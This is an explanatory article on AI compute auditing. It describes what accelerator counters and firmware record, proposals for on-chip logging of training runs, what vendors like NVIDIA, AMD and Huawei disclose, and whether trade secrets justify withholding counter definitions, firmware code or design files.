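# Disclosure of accelerator firmware and usage telemetry to compute auditors

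## What an accelerator records about its use, and who can see it

A compute audit independently checks claims about how much AI computing an organisation did, where, and for what. This computing happens on accelerators, processors for training and running AI models, such as NVIDIA's data-centre graphics processors (GPUs) or Google's TPUs. Auditors depend heavily on the vendor, the company that designs the accelerator. The vendor writes the firmware, the low-level program on the accelerator's own control processors, and defines the usage telemetry, the measurements of activity, power, memory traffic and errors that the accelerator reports while it runs.

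An operator that runs 10,000 accelerators might declare that it did no training run above $10^{25}$ FLOP in the past year. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one of the additions or multiplications that make up a neural network's computation, and it is the usual unit for measuring AI computing. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP poses systemic risk (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*).

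*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) puts the peak rate of an NVIDIA H100, a common data-centre GPU, at about $10^{15}$ FLOP per second. Ten thousand H100s at full speed would pass the threshold in under twelve days. Real workloads never hold the peak rate, so the estimate has to account for utilisation, the share of that rate the chip achieves. At an assumed 40% utilisation, the run takes 29 days. The auditor therefore has to rule out a month-long run at any point in the year, in a data centre that was probably busy with other work throughout.

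### From the chip to the billing records

The evidence of an accelerator's use starts with performance counters, which are hardware registers in the chip that tally events such as instructions executed or bytes moved. Ansari, drawing on work by the research organisation RAND, lists what the H100 already tracks, including floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses, power, and traffic over the links to other chips and to the host computer. A counter records only a running total and does not identify the program that caused the count or the customer who ran it.

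Firmware is the next layer up. On many NVIDIA GPUs, much of it runs on a small control processor called the GPU System Processor. According to NVIDIA's *GSP Firmware*, a chapter of the driver manual, this processor takes over start-up and management tasks that the driver used to perform on the host's main processor. An operator can look up the firmware's version number with a standard command, which helps an audit but doesn't show what work the GPU has done. The firmware matters more because software reads the counters through its interfaces, so if it misreported a count, every layer above would receive the wrong number. Ansari points out that engineers designed those counters for debugging, not to withstand tampering.

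The driver, which sits above the firmware, is the program on the host computer through which applications use the accelerator. NVIDIA supplies a software library for reading measurements through the driver. A user takes one sample, lets the work run and takes a second sample, and the library uses NVIDIA's formula to calculate a metric for the interval. Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring*, point out that the raw counter values "cannot be retrieved directly", but they found the interface well suited to monitoring. Samples must be at least 100 milliseconds apart, but the counters run continuously in between, so a short burst of work still shows up in the average.

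Monitoring software then collects these metrics from all the machines. NVIDIA's product, the Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM), takes a reading every second by default. Its metric names are easy to misread, especially "utilisation". Omnia's *DCGM Metrics*, part of the documentation for a toolkit that sets up computing clusters, defines GPU utilisation as the percentage of time during which at least one program was executing on the chip. This is a different quantity from the 40% above, because a program that ran continuously on only a fifth of the chip would score 100%.

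DCGM has finer gauges, which NVIDIA's *Profiling* defines one by one:

- *SM activity* is the fraction of time during which a multiprocessor (one of the blocks of arithmetic units that make up a GPU) had work assigned to it, averaged over all of them. The program that occupies a fifth of the chip scores 0.2 here. Work that is merely waiting for data from memory still counts as active.
- *Tensor activity* is the fraction of cycles in which the matrix-multiplying circuits were active. For AI work this comes closest to real utilisation. Even so, a reading of 0.2 could mean that a fifth of the multiprocessors ran flat out, that all of them ran at a fifth of capacity, or that all of them ran flat out for a fifth of the time.
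- *Memory and link activity* cover the traffic to the chip's own memory and, over NVLink, to neighbouring accelerators. Heavy NVLink traffic is a hint, though no more than that, that many chips were working on one job.

All of these are averages over an interval, and NVIDIA warns that they do not identify the program or instruction behind a value. The record can also have gaps, because developers' tools compete for the same counters. An administrator may therefore pause collection for a whole machine, and DCGM then returns blanks until someone resumes it. An auditor cannot tell from the blanks alone whether an engineer was tuning code or hiding a job during that time.

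The operator decides how much of this data is kept until an audit. By default, Omnia stores a reading every ten seconds in a time-series database for NVIDIA's accelerators and, through a separate tool, for AMD's. At that interval, 10,000 accelerators produce about 86 million readings a day for each metric. Cluster-management software can show the same counters to the people who run the data centre. NVIDIA's *GPU Profiling Metrics* explains how to turn this on in its Run:ai product.

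The top layer is the records that a cloud provider keeps for business reasons. Ansari lists hardware configuration, chip-hours, accelerator types, the layout of the network between them, power draw and network bandwidth. Providers already use such data for billing and fraud detection, so he rates this source as deployable now. It is also the layer that links machine time to a customer. At 40% utilisation, a run of $10^{25}$ FLOP takes about 7 million H100-hours, which would be hard to miss in billing records. But an AI developer that uses its own data centre generates no invoices for that use, and if a customer splits the work among several providers, each has records of only part of it.

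### Four parties and three kinds of disclosure

Four parties have a stake in these records. The vendor designs the accelerator and signs its firmware. The operator runs the machines. A customer rents them and supplies the models and data, unless the operator is an AI developer running its own models. The auditor checks the operator's claims and, ideally, is independent of the other three.

What these parties might disclose to an auditor comes in three kinds, and arguments about "opening up the chip" often run them together.

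**Technical documentation** explains what the measurements mean. NVIDIA specifies, for instance, that a tensor activity of 1 corresponds to one tensor instruction every other cycle. An auditor needs that definition to convert a reading of 0.93 into an amount of arithmetic. Much of the documentation is public, but not everything an auditor would need. NVIDIA's *Field Identifiers*, which lists DCGM's measurements, cautions that a given GPU may not support every field.

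**Firmware code** affects whether the accelerator behaves as documented. Even if a manual defines a counter correctly, the firmware may stop reporting it under a condition the manual omits. NVIDIA publishes firmware as binary machine code, without the source code. The Phoronix news article *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git* covers one such release. Anyone can download these files and compute their fingerprints, but working out from them what the firmware does is much harder.

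Unlike documentation and source code, **telemetry**, live or stored, records what particular machines did on particular days. The operator holds it and may refuse to share it because it could expose customers' work. The vendor owns the documentation and source code and may refuse to share them to protect its trade secrets. An audit therefore needs both companies to cooperate.

Access today looks roughly like this:

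| | Documentation | Firmware code | Telemetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | All of it | Source code | Whatever operators send to it |
| Operator | Published manuals | Binary files | Everything the software exposes on its own machines |
| Customer | Published manuals | Binary files | Its own jobs, as far as the operator grants access |
| Auditor | Published manuals | Binary files | Whatever the operator hands over |

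Customers on shared machines usually cannot read the profiling counters, because NVIDIA restricts them to users with administrator rights, which the operator usually keeps. NVIDIA's own access is growing. Its *Data Collection Rationale* lists the data it gathers from machines that operators enrol in its Fleet Intelligence service, including serial numbers, firmware and driver versions, network addresses, clock speeds, memory use and errors. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reported on 30 November that the service covers more than 100,000 GPUs and that NVIDIA plans to require it of specialist AI cloud providers outside the United States.

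The auditor has no data source of its own. Ansari finds the same gap in the EU's AI Act, the American executive order of 2023 (since revoked) and Britain's voluntary arrangements, all of which rely on compute figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical means of checking them.

### Shavit's proposal and its successors

The proposal that accelerators should keep a log for inspectors goes back to Shavit's 2023 paper, which describes a three-stage scheme with two parties. The "Prover", corresponding to the operator, owns the chips and wants to show that it kept the rules on training. The "Verifier", corresponding to the auditor, checks whether it did. Shavit assumes the Prover is willing to cheat only if it can still appear compliant.

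1. *On the chip.* At random moments the firmware briefly freezes the accelerator and copies out the model weights (the numbers that training adjusts) from its memory. The operator stores the copy. The firmware computes a hash, a short fingerprint that practically no other data would match, and either keeps it where only firmware can write or signs it and sends it to a server that the auditor trusts. The timing has to be random, since an operator who knew the schedule could swap in innocent weights just beforehand.
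2. *At the data centre.* The operator keeps a transcript of each training run: the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. The auditor then checks that this transcript would really have produced the logged weights, using a procedure that neither exposes the data nor repeats the whole run.
3. *In the supply chain.* Governments track accelerators from the few companies that make them, so that nobody can train on a stock of chips that the auditor has never heard of.

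An inspector would need to examine surprisingly few chips. In Shavit's derivation, the number $s$ to sample in each monitoring period depends on the share of the operator's chips that would hold a telltale snapshot. With $q$ for that share,

$$q = \frac{H}{a\,C\,T}\,\bigl(1-e^{-f\,T_m}\bigr), \qquad s \ge \frac{T_m}{T} \times \frac{\ln(1-p)}{\ln(1-q)}$$

$H$ is the threshold in FLOP, $a$ is the FLOP one chip can do in a day, $T$ is the length of the run in days, and $C$ is the number of chips the operator owns. The fraction in the formula for $q$ is the share of those chips that the run needs. The bracketed term after it is the chance that a participating chip logged at least one snapshot during a monitoring period of $T_m$ days, at $f$ snapshots a day. $p$ is the probability of detection the auditor wants.

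Shavit's settings are a 30-day period, one snapshot per chip every ten days, and a 90% chance of detection. If the operator with 10,000 H100s spread its forbidden run over a year on about 320 of them, about 3% of its chips would hold a snapshot that reveals the run. Under Shavit's settings, roughly 75 random inspections a year would then be enough. The guarantee covers only runs of at least twice the threshold, because a snapshot taken before a run crosses the threshold is not evidence of a violation.

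The scheme depends on the vendor. The hardware must refuse firmware without a valid signature, and the vendor must sign only versions that keep the log. Shavit cites a precedent, NVIDIA's use of a similar firmware mechanism to limit cryptocurrency mining on its GPUs. In a footnote, he notes that a vendor and an operator could collude on firmware with a backdoor that disables logging. This risk is a major reason to let an auditor see firmware code.

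He acknowledged other weaknesses. Someone with physical access to a chip can defeat its protections, which is why the inspections are needed. Hundreds of thousands of accelerators were already in use, many without the necessary security features. Firmware also has no straightforward way to distinguish training a neural network from other work, such as climate modelling, so some chips would need an exemption, and the guarantee would cover only the chips that the operator agreed to have monitored.

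Later work had the same goal but relied less on snapshots of weights. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O’Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers reports of simpler properties, such as the amount of compute, the hours of operation, the number of linked accelerators and their location. It adds that some mechanisms may require only changes to firmware or drivers, not new hardware.

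*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) makes Shavit's logging one of six largely independent layers of verification. The others are taps on the network between chips, external sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The paper also splits the auditor's question into three, which helps with the 10,000 accelerators: whether the operator described its declared workloads truthfully, whether the same machines did anything it left out, and whether it has other machines elsewhere. Telemetry helps mostly with the second question, through compute accounting, which means checking that the declared workloads add up to all the computing the hardware did. It doesn't help with the third, because readings from known accelerators cannot reveal a hidden data centre.

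Baker and colleagues doubt that evidence from the chip itself deserves much trust yet. They cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's security technologies, and the rarity of outside testing by leading security laboratories. Much of this evidence is indirect because it concerns processors other than AI accelerators, but they found no sign that accelerator makers follow stricter practices. Experts disagree widely about what better hardware could achieve. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* gives expert estimates for a system fit for use between states that range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

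By April 2026, little of this existed in hardware. Ansari says tamper-resistant metering on the chip still needs research, and cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years and wide deployment another four years. The cheap alternative is to adapt the counters accelerators already have. He considers this reasonable for domestic regulation where operators cooperate, but the weakest available design against an operator determined to cheat.

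## Deciding what to ask the vendor for

An auditor who works with the counters that accelerators already have needs the vendor mostly to explain them. It is tempting to ask for everything at once, source code included, but a vendor will resist such a request, and much of the material wouldn't help. The request should follow from what the audit has to find out. For the operator with 10,000 H100s, that comes to five questions:

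1. Is each accelerator genuine, and which model is it?
2. Where is it?
3. How many operations did it perform?
4. Was it training an AI model or running a finished one (inference)?
5. Which AI model ran on it?

### What "GPU utilisation" measures

The "GPU utilisation" figure on monitoring dashboards shows how easily an undefined counter can mislead. NVIDIA's catalogue of measurements names the figure but doesn't explain it. NVIDIA's *NVML API Reference Guide* (2025), the manual for the library that reads the measurements, explains that the figure counts only the time when some program, however small, was running.

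In the extreme case, a single thread on one multiprocessor can make the compute pipeline read 100% active, according to a reply in *GPU utilization*, a discussion on NVIDIA's developer forum. On an A100, an older data-centre GPU with 108 multiprocessors, SM activity would then be about 0.9%. The Kempner Institute's *DCGM Metrics Reference* describes a more ordinary case, in which the pipeline reading stays high while the chip is busy with overhead.

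Ten thousand H100s running at their peak rate for 30 days would do $2.6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. If GPU utilisation shows 100% on all of them for the month, the true total could be anywhere from almost nothing to that number, so an auditor couldn't tell from utilisation alone whether it passed the $10^{25}$ threshold.

An auditor who knows the definition can still use a low reading to limit how much computation the chips could have done. A chip does no arithmetic while no program is running, so an average of 20% caps the month's total at about $5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, half the threshold. This cap is an estimate because each reading covers only between a sixth of a second and one second, according to NVIDIA, so a system that stores a reading every ten seconds covers at most a tenth of the time.

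### Seven disclosures, from least to most revealing

A vendor could disclose seven things relevant to an audit, ordered roughly from the easiest to hand over to the most closely guarded.

1. *Verified peak rates for each number format.* These put a ceiling on what a fleet could have done. One "peak" figure is not enough, because an H100 does about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. NVIDIA's headline figures also assume a shortcut for matrices with many zeros, which doubles them again. The cost to the vendor is close to nothing, since it advertises these rates anyway. An auditor can test them on a few chips with a load generator that NVIDIA distributes. In NVIDIA's own example, an A100 reaches about 253 trillion FLOP per second while tensor activity reads 0.93. The advertised peak is 312 trillion, and 0.93 of that would be 290. A chip running below its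 top clock speed would explain the gap, because tensor activity is a share of clock cycles, however slow the clock.

2. *Exact counter definitions.* For each counter the auditor needs to know which events it counts, in which number formats, what the vendor divides the count by, and when the counter stops or resets. The divisor can be surprising. NVIDIA gives an example in which two partitions of one A100 are each 98.6% active while the whole chip reads 84.5%, because the partitions leave some of its multiprocessors unused. Writing the definitions down takes engineers' time and may give competitors hints about the design of the arithmetic units.

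3. *Reference measurements.* *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines hardware attestation as signed evidence from hardware components about their identity, configuration and operating state. To use such evidence, an auditor needs something to compare it with: the reference measurement, which is the expected fingerprint of approved firmware. A match shows that the chip runs the firmware the vendor released, though nothing about what that firmware does. The fingerprint gives away none of the code, so the main cost is the duty to publish one for every release. The auditor should also ask whether the chip refuses to go back to an older version. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats this protection as critical wherever firmware has to enforce rules that change over time.

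4. *Firmware interface documentation.* This covers the commands that the firmware accepts and the settings that software can change. It shows the auditor the routes by which an operator could pause, reset or reconfigure a measurement. Attackers would get the same list, and the vendor would find it harder to change the interface later.

5. *Instruction-set documentation.* The instruction set is the full list of machine operations that a chip can execute. With its documentation, an auditor can decode a compiled program and work out how much arithmetic it does, without relying on the counters. Rivals learn something about the hardware and the compiler. AMD has published its instruction sets for many years all the same, so vendors don't all agree on what is sensitive.

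6. *Firmware source code.* Source code is the most direct place to look for a hidden condition under which a counter stops counting. It also contains the vendor's methods and perhaps undiscovered security flaws, so a vendor would probably allow only a confidential review. Even then, Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, expect auditors to have more trouble verifying firmware on a proprietary chip than on a processor dedicated to monitoring.

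7. *Hardware design files.* Firmware can report only what the circuits count, and these files describe the circuits. They are the costliest thing to disclose, and they don't prove that the factory built what they describe. Baker and colleagues list that check, comparing a scan of a chip's layout with its design, as an unsolved research problem. A cheaper option, which Petrie and Aarne suggest for new chips, is to confine the monitoring to its own block and open only that block's design.

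*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) makes the broader request that companies open-source modules they already have, such as NVIDIA's GPU System Processor. It also proposes extending OpenTitan and Caliptra, two security hardware designs, into an open monitoring processor.

### The least disclosure for each question

The table assumes that the vendor is honest and the operator may not be.

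| Audit question | Least the vendor must disclose | What the auditor needs from elsewhere | How good the answer is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine, and which model? | The means to check the chip's signature; reference measurements | A fresh signed report from the chip | Strong, short of a physical attack |
| Where? | The same, plus the time the chip takes to sign | Timed replies to servers at known places, or a visit | A region from timing, a building from a visit |
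| How many operations? | Peak rates, counter definitions, reference measurements | Telemetry for the whole period | A usable estimate, if the records are complete |
| Training or inference? | Definitions of the memory and link counters | The operator's job records | An indication |
| Which AI model? | Reference measurements; firmware interface documentation | Fingerprints of the declared models; software that outsiders can check | Not yet reliable at scale |

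An auditor needs little from the vendor to establish a GPU's **identity**. NVIDIA's telemetry already includes a serial number and a unique identifier for each GPU, but software reports both, and an operator who controls the host computer could substitute others. A signature made with a key inside the chip is much harder to fake, though someone with physical access may still be able to defeat it by loading unauthorised firmware. Petrie and Aarne describe the usual method, which is to briefly disturb the voltage at the exact moment the chip checks the firmware's signature.

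**Location** checks rely on the same signature. NVIDIA's catalogue has fields for the chassis serial number and rack slot, which would help an inspector find a chip inside a building but don't show which country the building is in. Timing can show this, because a signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. A chip whose signed reply arrives within 5 milliseconds of the request is at most 500 kilometres away. If signing takes 50 milliseconds, the limit grows to more than 5,000 kilometres unless the auditor subtracts the signing time, so the vendor must disclose it.

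The vendor's explanations matter most for the number of operations. The first two disclosures are enough for auditors to estimate it from the readings, and the reference measurements guard against altered firmware.

No counter shows whether chips are doing **training or inference**. During training, chips exchange updates to the model's weights, so heavy, regular traffic between many chips over several weeks suggests a training run. But inference on large models also uses many chips and produces heavy traffic. If the operator's job records leave doubt, the auditor could use instruction-set documentation to decode a sample of the programs and look for the steps that change weights.

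The identity of **the AI model** is the hardest of the five to establish. One way to establish it is to run the work in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor whose code outsiders can verify remotely and whose data the machine's owner cannot read. Ansari considers NVIDIA's version on the H100 the most relevant today because the protected area is on the accelerator itself. He also sees a use for Intel's TDX, which could in principle isolate the whole virtual machine that runs the training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that a usable system is one to four years away. H100s already support this protection for single chips, but it is unclear how well it withstands a determined attacker.

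Better documentation won't remove a further obstacle, which is that the operator may disguise its code, model and data. Baker and colleagues list as an open problem how an auditor with trustworthy system software could then verify which code ran and where the model and data were in memory.

Distrust of the vendor changes the request more than any of the five questions does. If rival states suspect each other's suppliers, a matching reference measurement proves only that the chip runs the vendor's firmware, which may contain a backdoor. The auditor then has to ask for source code and eventually design files.

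Some audits also need the vendor to build something. Shavit's log of weight snapshots, for example, requires new firmware signed by the vendor. Petrie and Aarne expect such changes to need substantial help from chip designers. They add that several manufacturers make components for each accelerator, so the help doesn't have to come from the accelerator's main designer.

### What NVIDIA publishes

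NVIDIA has opened one important layer, the kernel modules, which are the parts of the driver that run inside the core of the operating system. *NVIDIA Transitions Fully Towards Open-Source GPU Kernel Modules* (Armstrong, 2024) announced the full move to open modules. NVIDIA now releases their source code with every driver version, so an auditor can read the code and compile it independently. Blackwell, the generation after the H100's Hopper, works only with the open modules, and so does the trusted execution environment.

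Much of the logic that matters to an audit is in the firmware of the GPU System Processor, one layer below the driver's kernel modules. According to NVIDIA, the driver uses this firmware by default on every GPU generation since Turing (2018). The source code of the kernel modules shows which requests the driver sends to the firmware, but not how the firmware produces its responses. The manual gives a driver setting that turns the firmware off, after which the version query returns "N/A". An auditor should check this first, because reviewing the firmware is of little use if the operator has turned it off.

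Linux developers have begun to document how this firmware starts. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, Hopper and Blackwell chips start up in three steps:

1. The Foundation Security Processor starts from read-only memory inside the chip as soon as power comes on. It is the chip's root of trust, the part on which its other security checks depend.
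2. The driver sends this processor a message with the location of a small loader program, the loader's hash, a public key and a signature.
3. The security processor checks the signature and starts the loader, which then checks and starts the GPU System Processor's firmware.

This is useful, but the driver supplies the public key along with the signature, and the page does not explain how the security processor checks that the key is NVIDIA's. The chip presumably holds a fingerprint of the right key, but an auditor should ask NVIDIA to confirm this.

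The same page covers an interface for reading and changing settings, including error correction, NVLink configuration and the trusted execution environment, without a firmware update. Each setting has one value for the current session and another that applies after a restart. The firmware's fingerprint alone therefore doesn't determine how the chip behaves, and the auditor also needs both values of the relevant settings. The kernel developers wrote the page to help people understand their code, and they warn that it may change.

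NVIDIA's public documentation of its counters is extensive, yet it leaves at least four points for an auditor to raise:

- *Number formats.* NVIDIA lists separate counters for tensor operations under abbreviations such as HMMA, IMMA and DMMA, without spelling out the formats. The Kempner Institute reads DMMA as 32-bit arithmetic, whereas NVIDIA's lists of machine instructions use the name for a double-precision operation. An H100's matrix circuits are roughly seven times faster in the 32-bit format, so the wrong reading would badly distort an estimate.
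- *Link traffic.* One NVIDIA page defines NVLink traffic as excluding protocol headers, and another defines it as including them.
- *Resets.* The energy counter gives consumption since the driver last reloaded. An operator who reloads the driver therefore restarts the count.
- *Gaps.* Some counters keep a running total of active cycles. Such a total could reveal work done while an administrator had paused collection, provided that the counter goes on running during the pause, and the catalogue doesn't settle this.

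These questions fit on one page, and NVIDIA could answer them without disclosing any code.

### What other vendors publish

AMD documents its GPU instruction sets more openly than NVIDIA does. It has released manuals for GPUs as far back as the R600 of 2006, and now offers machine-readable versions with a sample program for decoding instructions. These cover CDNA, the architecture of its data-centre accelerators, so an auditor can already disassemble a program compiled for them.

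AMD's *Pipeline metrics* defines four counters that an auditor can check against each other. The cycles that groups of threads spend waiting on memory, waiting to issue an instruction and actively working should add up to the fourth counter, their total cycles. A mismatch in the operator's records would point to an error or to tampering.

AMD has disclosed less about its firmware. Phoronix's *AMD Publishes Micro Engine Scheduler "MES" Firmware Documentation* reports that AMD released a description of the firmware that schedules work on the GPU in May 2024. The start-up Tiny Corp had complained about faults in the firmware while testing AMD's gaming cards. AMD had also decided to release the source code, which was still in legal review. The description covers RDNA 3, the design of the gaming cards, and is an overview that AMD says is not meant as a programming guide.

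Huawei began later and has moved quickly. In September 2025 the head of its Ascend accelerator business promised to open core software components that December, according to Huawei's *Ascend* (2025). CANN's *driver* (2025), the public repository for the Ascend driver, appeared that month. Its listed parts include the management interface, code for collecting performance data, and the layer that connects software to the hardware, but not the firmware on the device.

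In August 2026, Huawei also presented the open-source release of its compiler's intermediate language, according to Open Source For You's *Huawei Open Sources AscendNPU IR And Triton-Ascend* (2026). That language is still a level above the machine instructions that AMD documents. Huawei has its own 8-bit number format, HiFloat8, for which an auditor would need a separate peak rate.

Intel's arrangement on Linux resembles NVIDIA's. Its graphics drivers are part of the kernel's public source code, but the scheduling firmware they load is a binary file. Google's TPUs present a different difficulty, because Google both designs the chips and operates them in its own data centres. An auditor would have to ask the company under audit the questions it would otherwise ask the vendor.

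## Whether vendors should disclose: the trade-secret objection and the replies

NVIDIA could fill the gaps in its counter documentation without handing over any code. The case for asking it to do so is that auditors have to know what an accelerator's counters measure, and only the vendor knows for certain.

The meaning of the unexplained abbreviation DMMA can determine whether an auditor can rule out a training run above the $10^{25}$ FLOP threshold. Suppose the records of 10,000 H100s show that the circuits behind the DMMA counter were busy 40% of the time for 90 days. If DMMA means double-precision operations, the chips did about $2 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. If it means 32-bit operations, they did about $1.5 \times 10^{25}$, which is enough for such a run.

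More records from the same machines wouldn't settle which reading is right. An experiment might, since the auditor could run a double-precision program on its own H100 and see whether the counter moves. But an experiment covers only the conditions the auditor thinks to try. If a counter stops in some rare power state, the auditor almost certainly won't know about it, though the vendor's engineers may.

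Baker and colleagues take the argument furthest. For every layer of technology an audit relies on, from the auditor's own software down to the circuits, they list four steps: the designer discloses the design, someone confirms it is the real one, experts search it for vulnerabilities, and the vendor fixes what they find. They have in mind an agreement between rival states, in which chip designers, manufacturers, cloud providers and users might all collude against the auditor. They accept that trust would remove much of this work. For example, an auditor who trusts the chip's own counters doesn't need external sensors to estimate how much computing took place.

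The case for disclosing counter definitions is therefore much broader than the case for disclosing source code or hardware designs. Auditors need the definitions even when the vendor is honest, whereas the code and designs matter mainly to an auditor who suspects the vendor.

Vendors have a conflict of interest because the operators under audit are their customers. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of a US bill against chip smuggling, quotes the White House AI adviser David Sacks as saying that companies "turn a blind eye" to smuggling because it is profitable. NVIDIA rejects that description. According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), its chief executive told senators on 3 December that computers with NVIDIA chips had been smuggled into China, but that the company had never knowingly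 diverted its technology. Nothing in this dispute suggests that NVIDIA misreports a counter, but it does show why an auditor might want evidence beyond the vendor's own statements.

### What vendors and their associations have said

The chip industry's public objections are mostly to the Chip Security Act rather than to compute audits. The Action Fund defends the bill, which was still before Congress at the time of the December hearing. A 2025 amendment text from the House Rules Committee would require exported AI chips to have a mechanism for verifying their location, and would require licensed exporters to report signs of diversion. The location requirement calls for a new function in the chip, whereas most of what an auditor needs from the vendor is information about existing functions.

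In the Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), its president, John Neuffer, opposed "blanket mandates for new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" and warned that complex and costly features could undermine trust in American chips. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that NVIDIA, AMD and Intel had earlier neither openly opposed nor endorsed the bill. CSIS thinks their main worry was that customers abroad might come to see American chips as instruments of American regulation, though this is its interpretation and not something the companies said.

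Mike Flynn of the Information Technology Industry Council, another trade association, makes the objection most relevant to compute audits. In DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, he criticises a later version of the bill for raising the possibility of "workload verification methods". He argues that having to report to the US government on the tasks that chips run would deepen the privacy and security worries of friendly governments and companies, and that Chinese vendors could then sell their own chips as free of tracking.

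NVIDIA's best-known contribution, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (August 2025), is about remote control of its chips. Neither it nor Flynn mentions trade secrets.

The trade-secret objection comes mostly from people describing what vendors think, not from vendors themselves. Baker and colleagues expect that securing the whole technology stack could require significant disclosures of intellectual property, but add that these may matter less than they first appear to. The vendors' conduct is consistent with the objection, since NVIDIA releases its firmware only as binary files and AMD put its planned source release through legal review. No company has published the argument in the form examined next, which is a reconstruction of what a vendor would probably say.

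### The trade-secret argument

A vendor could argue that the material has commercial value because rivals don't have it, that giving it to an auditor creates a risk that rivals will get it, and that the likely harm is greater than the benefit of the audit. A refusal is reasonable only if all three claims are true of the particular item, and the items differ a great deal. The grades below are rough judgements, and the last column assumes that the vendor is honest unless otherwise noted.

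| Disclosure | Value to a rival | Harm from a leak | What the audit loses without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak rates | None, as vendors advertise them | None | A ceiling on the total |
| Counter definitions | Slight | Slight | An estimate that could be wrong several times over |
| Reference measurements | None where the firmware files are public | None | The check for altered firmware |
| Firmware interface documentation | Moderate | Moderate, mostly from attackers | Knowledge of how an operator could pause or reset a count |
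| Instruction-set documentation | Moderate, though AMD publishes its own | Moderate | A count of operations that doesn't rely on the counters |
| Firmware source code | High | High | Little, unless the auditor suspects a hidden condition |
| Hardware design files | Very high | Very high | Little, unless the auditor suspects the circuits |

The objection's first step, that secrecy makes the material valuable, is plainly true of the hardware design. CSIS estimates that designing a leading AI GPU costs more than $500 million on a 5-nanometre manufacturing process, and cites projections above $700 million for 3 nanometres and below. A rival that obtained the design files could skip some of that work. The same reasoning applies to firmware source code, which contains years of solutions to problems that every accelerator company faces.

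The trade-secret objection doesn't apply to a reference measurement, which reveals none of the firmware's code. Counter definitions are nearly as harmless. A rival that wants to know what DMMA means can buy an H100 and run the same experiment as the auditor. A complete set of definitions might still show which bottlenecks NVIDIA's engineers thought worth measuring, so it probably has some value to a rival. A vendor may also dislike exact definitions because they make it easier to show how far real workloads fall short of the advertised speed. Showing this would embarrass the vendor, but it wouldn't give a competitor a secret to use in its own chips.

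**The second step**, the risk of a leak, depends on how many people see the material and whether they can take copies away. A vendor can keep source code on its own premises and let reviewers read it there, as some confidential review programmes do. It can't control a one-page definition in the same way, because a reviewer could remember it, but leaking the definition would also do the least damage.

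In reply to the fear of leaks, Baker and colleagues say that much leading AI chip technology has reportedly been stolen already, which may limit the harm from disclosing it. They cite press reports about an engineer accused in 2024 of taking Google's GPU and TPU secrets to start-ups in China, and about the February 2022 theft from NVIDIA.

That month, an extortion group called Lapsus$ broke into NVIDIA's network and claimed to have copied about a terabyte of data. NVIDIA confirmed that the intruders had taken employees' login details and some proprietary information, and had begun to leak it online. The leaked files included source code for DLSS, NVIDIA's software for producing sharper video-game images at higher speed. Among other things, the group demanded that NVIDIA open-source its graphics drivers and remove its limit on cryptocurrency mining, which Shavit cites as a precedent for firmware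 that logs training runs.

The theft doesn't settle the matter. Lapsus$ could take only what existed in February 2022, a month before NVIDIA announced the H100, and the company has since released another generation of accelerators and years of firmware updates. The group also published only part of NVIDIA's material, in no clear order. A rival can learn little about a data-centre chip's firmware from source code for a graphics feature, and disorganised files are less useful than a current, complete version that engineers have organised for a reviewer.

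A company that knowingly builds on stolen code can also be sued in most large markets, so theft mainly helps rivals beyond the reach of those courts, who may well be the ones NVIDIA worries about most. But the same deterrent would apply to material leaked from an auditor, so this is a weak argument for either side.

If anything, the break-in at Nvidia gives vendors a reason to be more careful. Nvidia has a large security team and still lost the files. An audit firm or a small government agency might protect them less well, and every additional copy gives a thief another target. Nvidia's revenue has grown rapidly since then, so the company evidently survived the loss. But nobody outside the company can say how much the theft cost, or how much a theft of current accelerator firmware would cost.

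**The third step** compares this harm with the benefit of the audit. Baker and colleagues reply that greater confidence in the security of their products may at least partly compensate vendors. They make the point in a footnote and don't estimate the gain. The gain is plausible for some buyers. An AI developer with valuable model weights, for example, might prefer a chip whose firmware outsiders have examined, but it is unclear whether it would pay more for one.

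Baker and colleagues also suggest that disclosure could help American vendors sell more chips. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to whole countries because it can't see how buyers use them. If it could verify their use, it could replace some of those bans with narrower rules. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund makes the same argument for location checks.

Flynn predicts the opposite effect, and CSIS offers a comparison that supports his view. Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying the American F-35 fighter jet, partly because of concern that the United States could exert control through its embedded software. Accelerator buyers might react the same way to chips that send data to the US government, but they seem unlikely to react that way to better documentation. A definition of tensor activity transmits no data, and foreign customers could use it to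 check their own machines.

The trade-secret objection fails for peak rates, counter definitions and reference measurements, where there is almost no secret to lose. It is persuasive for hardware designs, because they are the most valuable item on the list and don't on their own prove what the factory built. For firmware source code, it depends on whether the auditor trusts the vendor. A national regulator that trusts the vendor may gain too little from reading the code to justify the risk, but the code may be the only useful evidence for rival states that suspect each other's suppliers.

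Even where the benefit of disclosure clearly outweighs the harm, a vendor may refuse, because it would bear the harm while the public and the auditor received most of the benefit. A large operator could ask for the definitions in its purchase contract. If that failed, someone would have to compel the vendor to disclose them.

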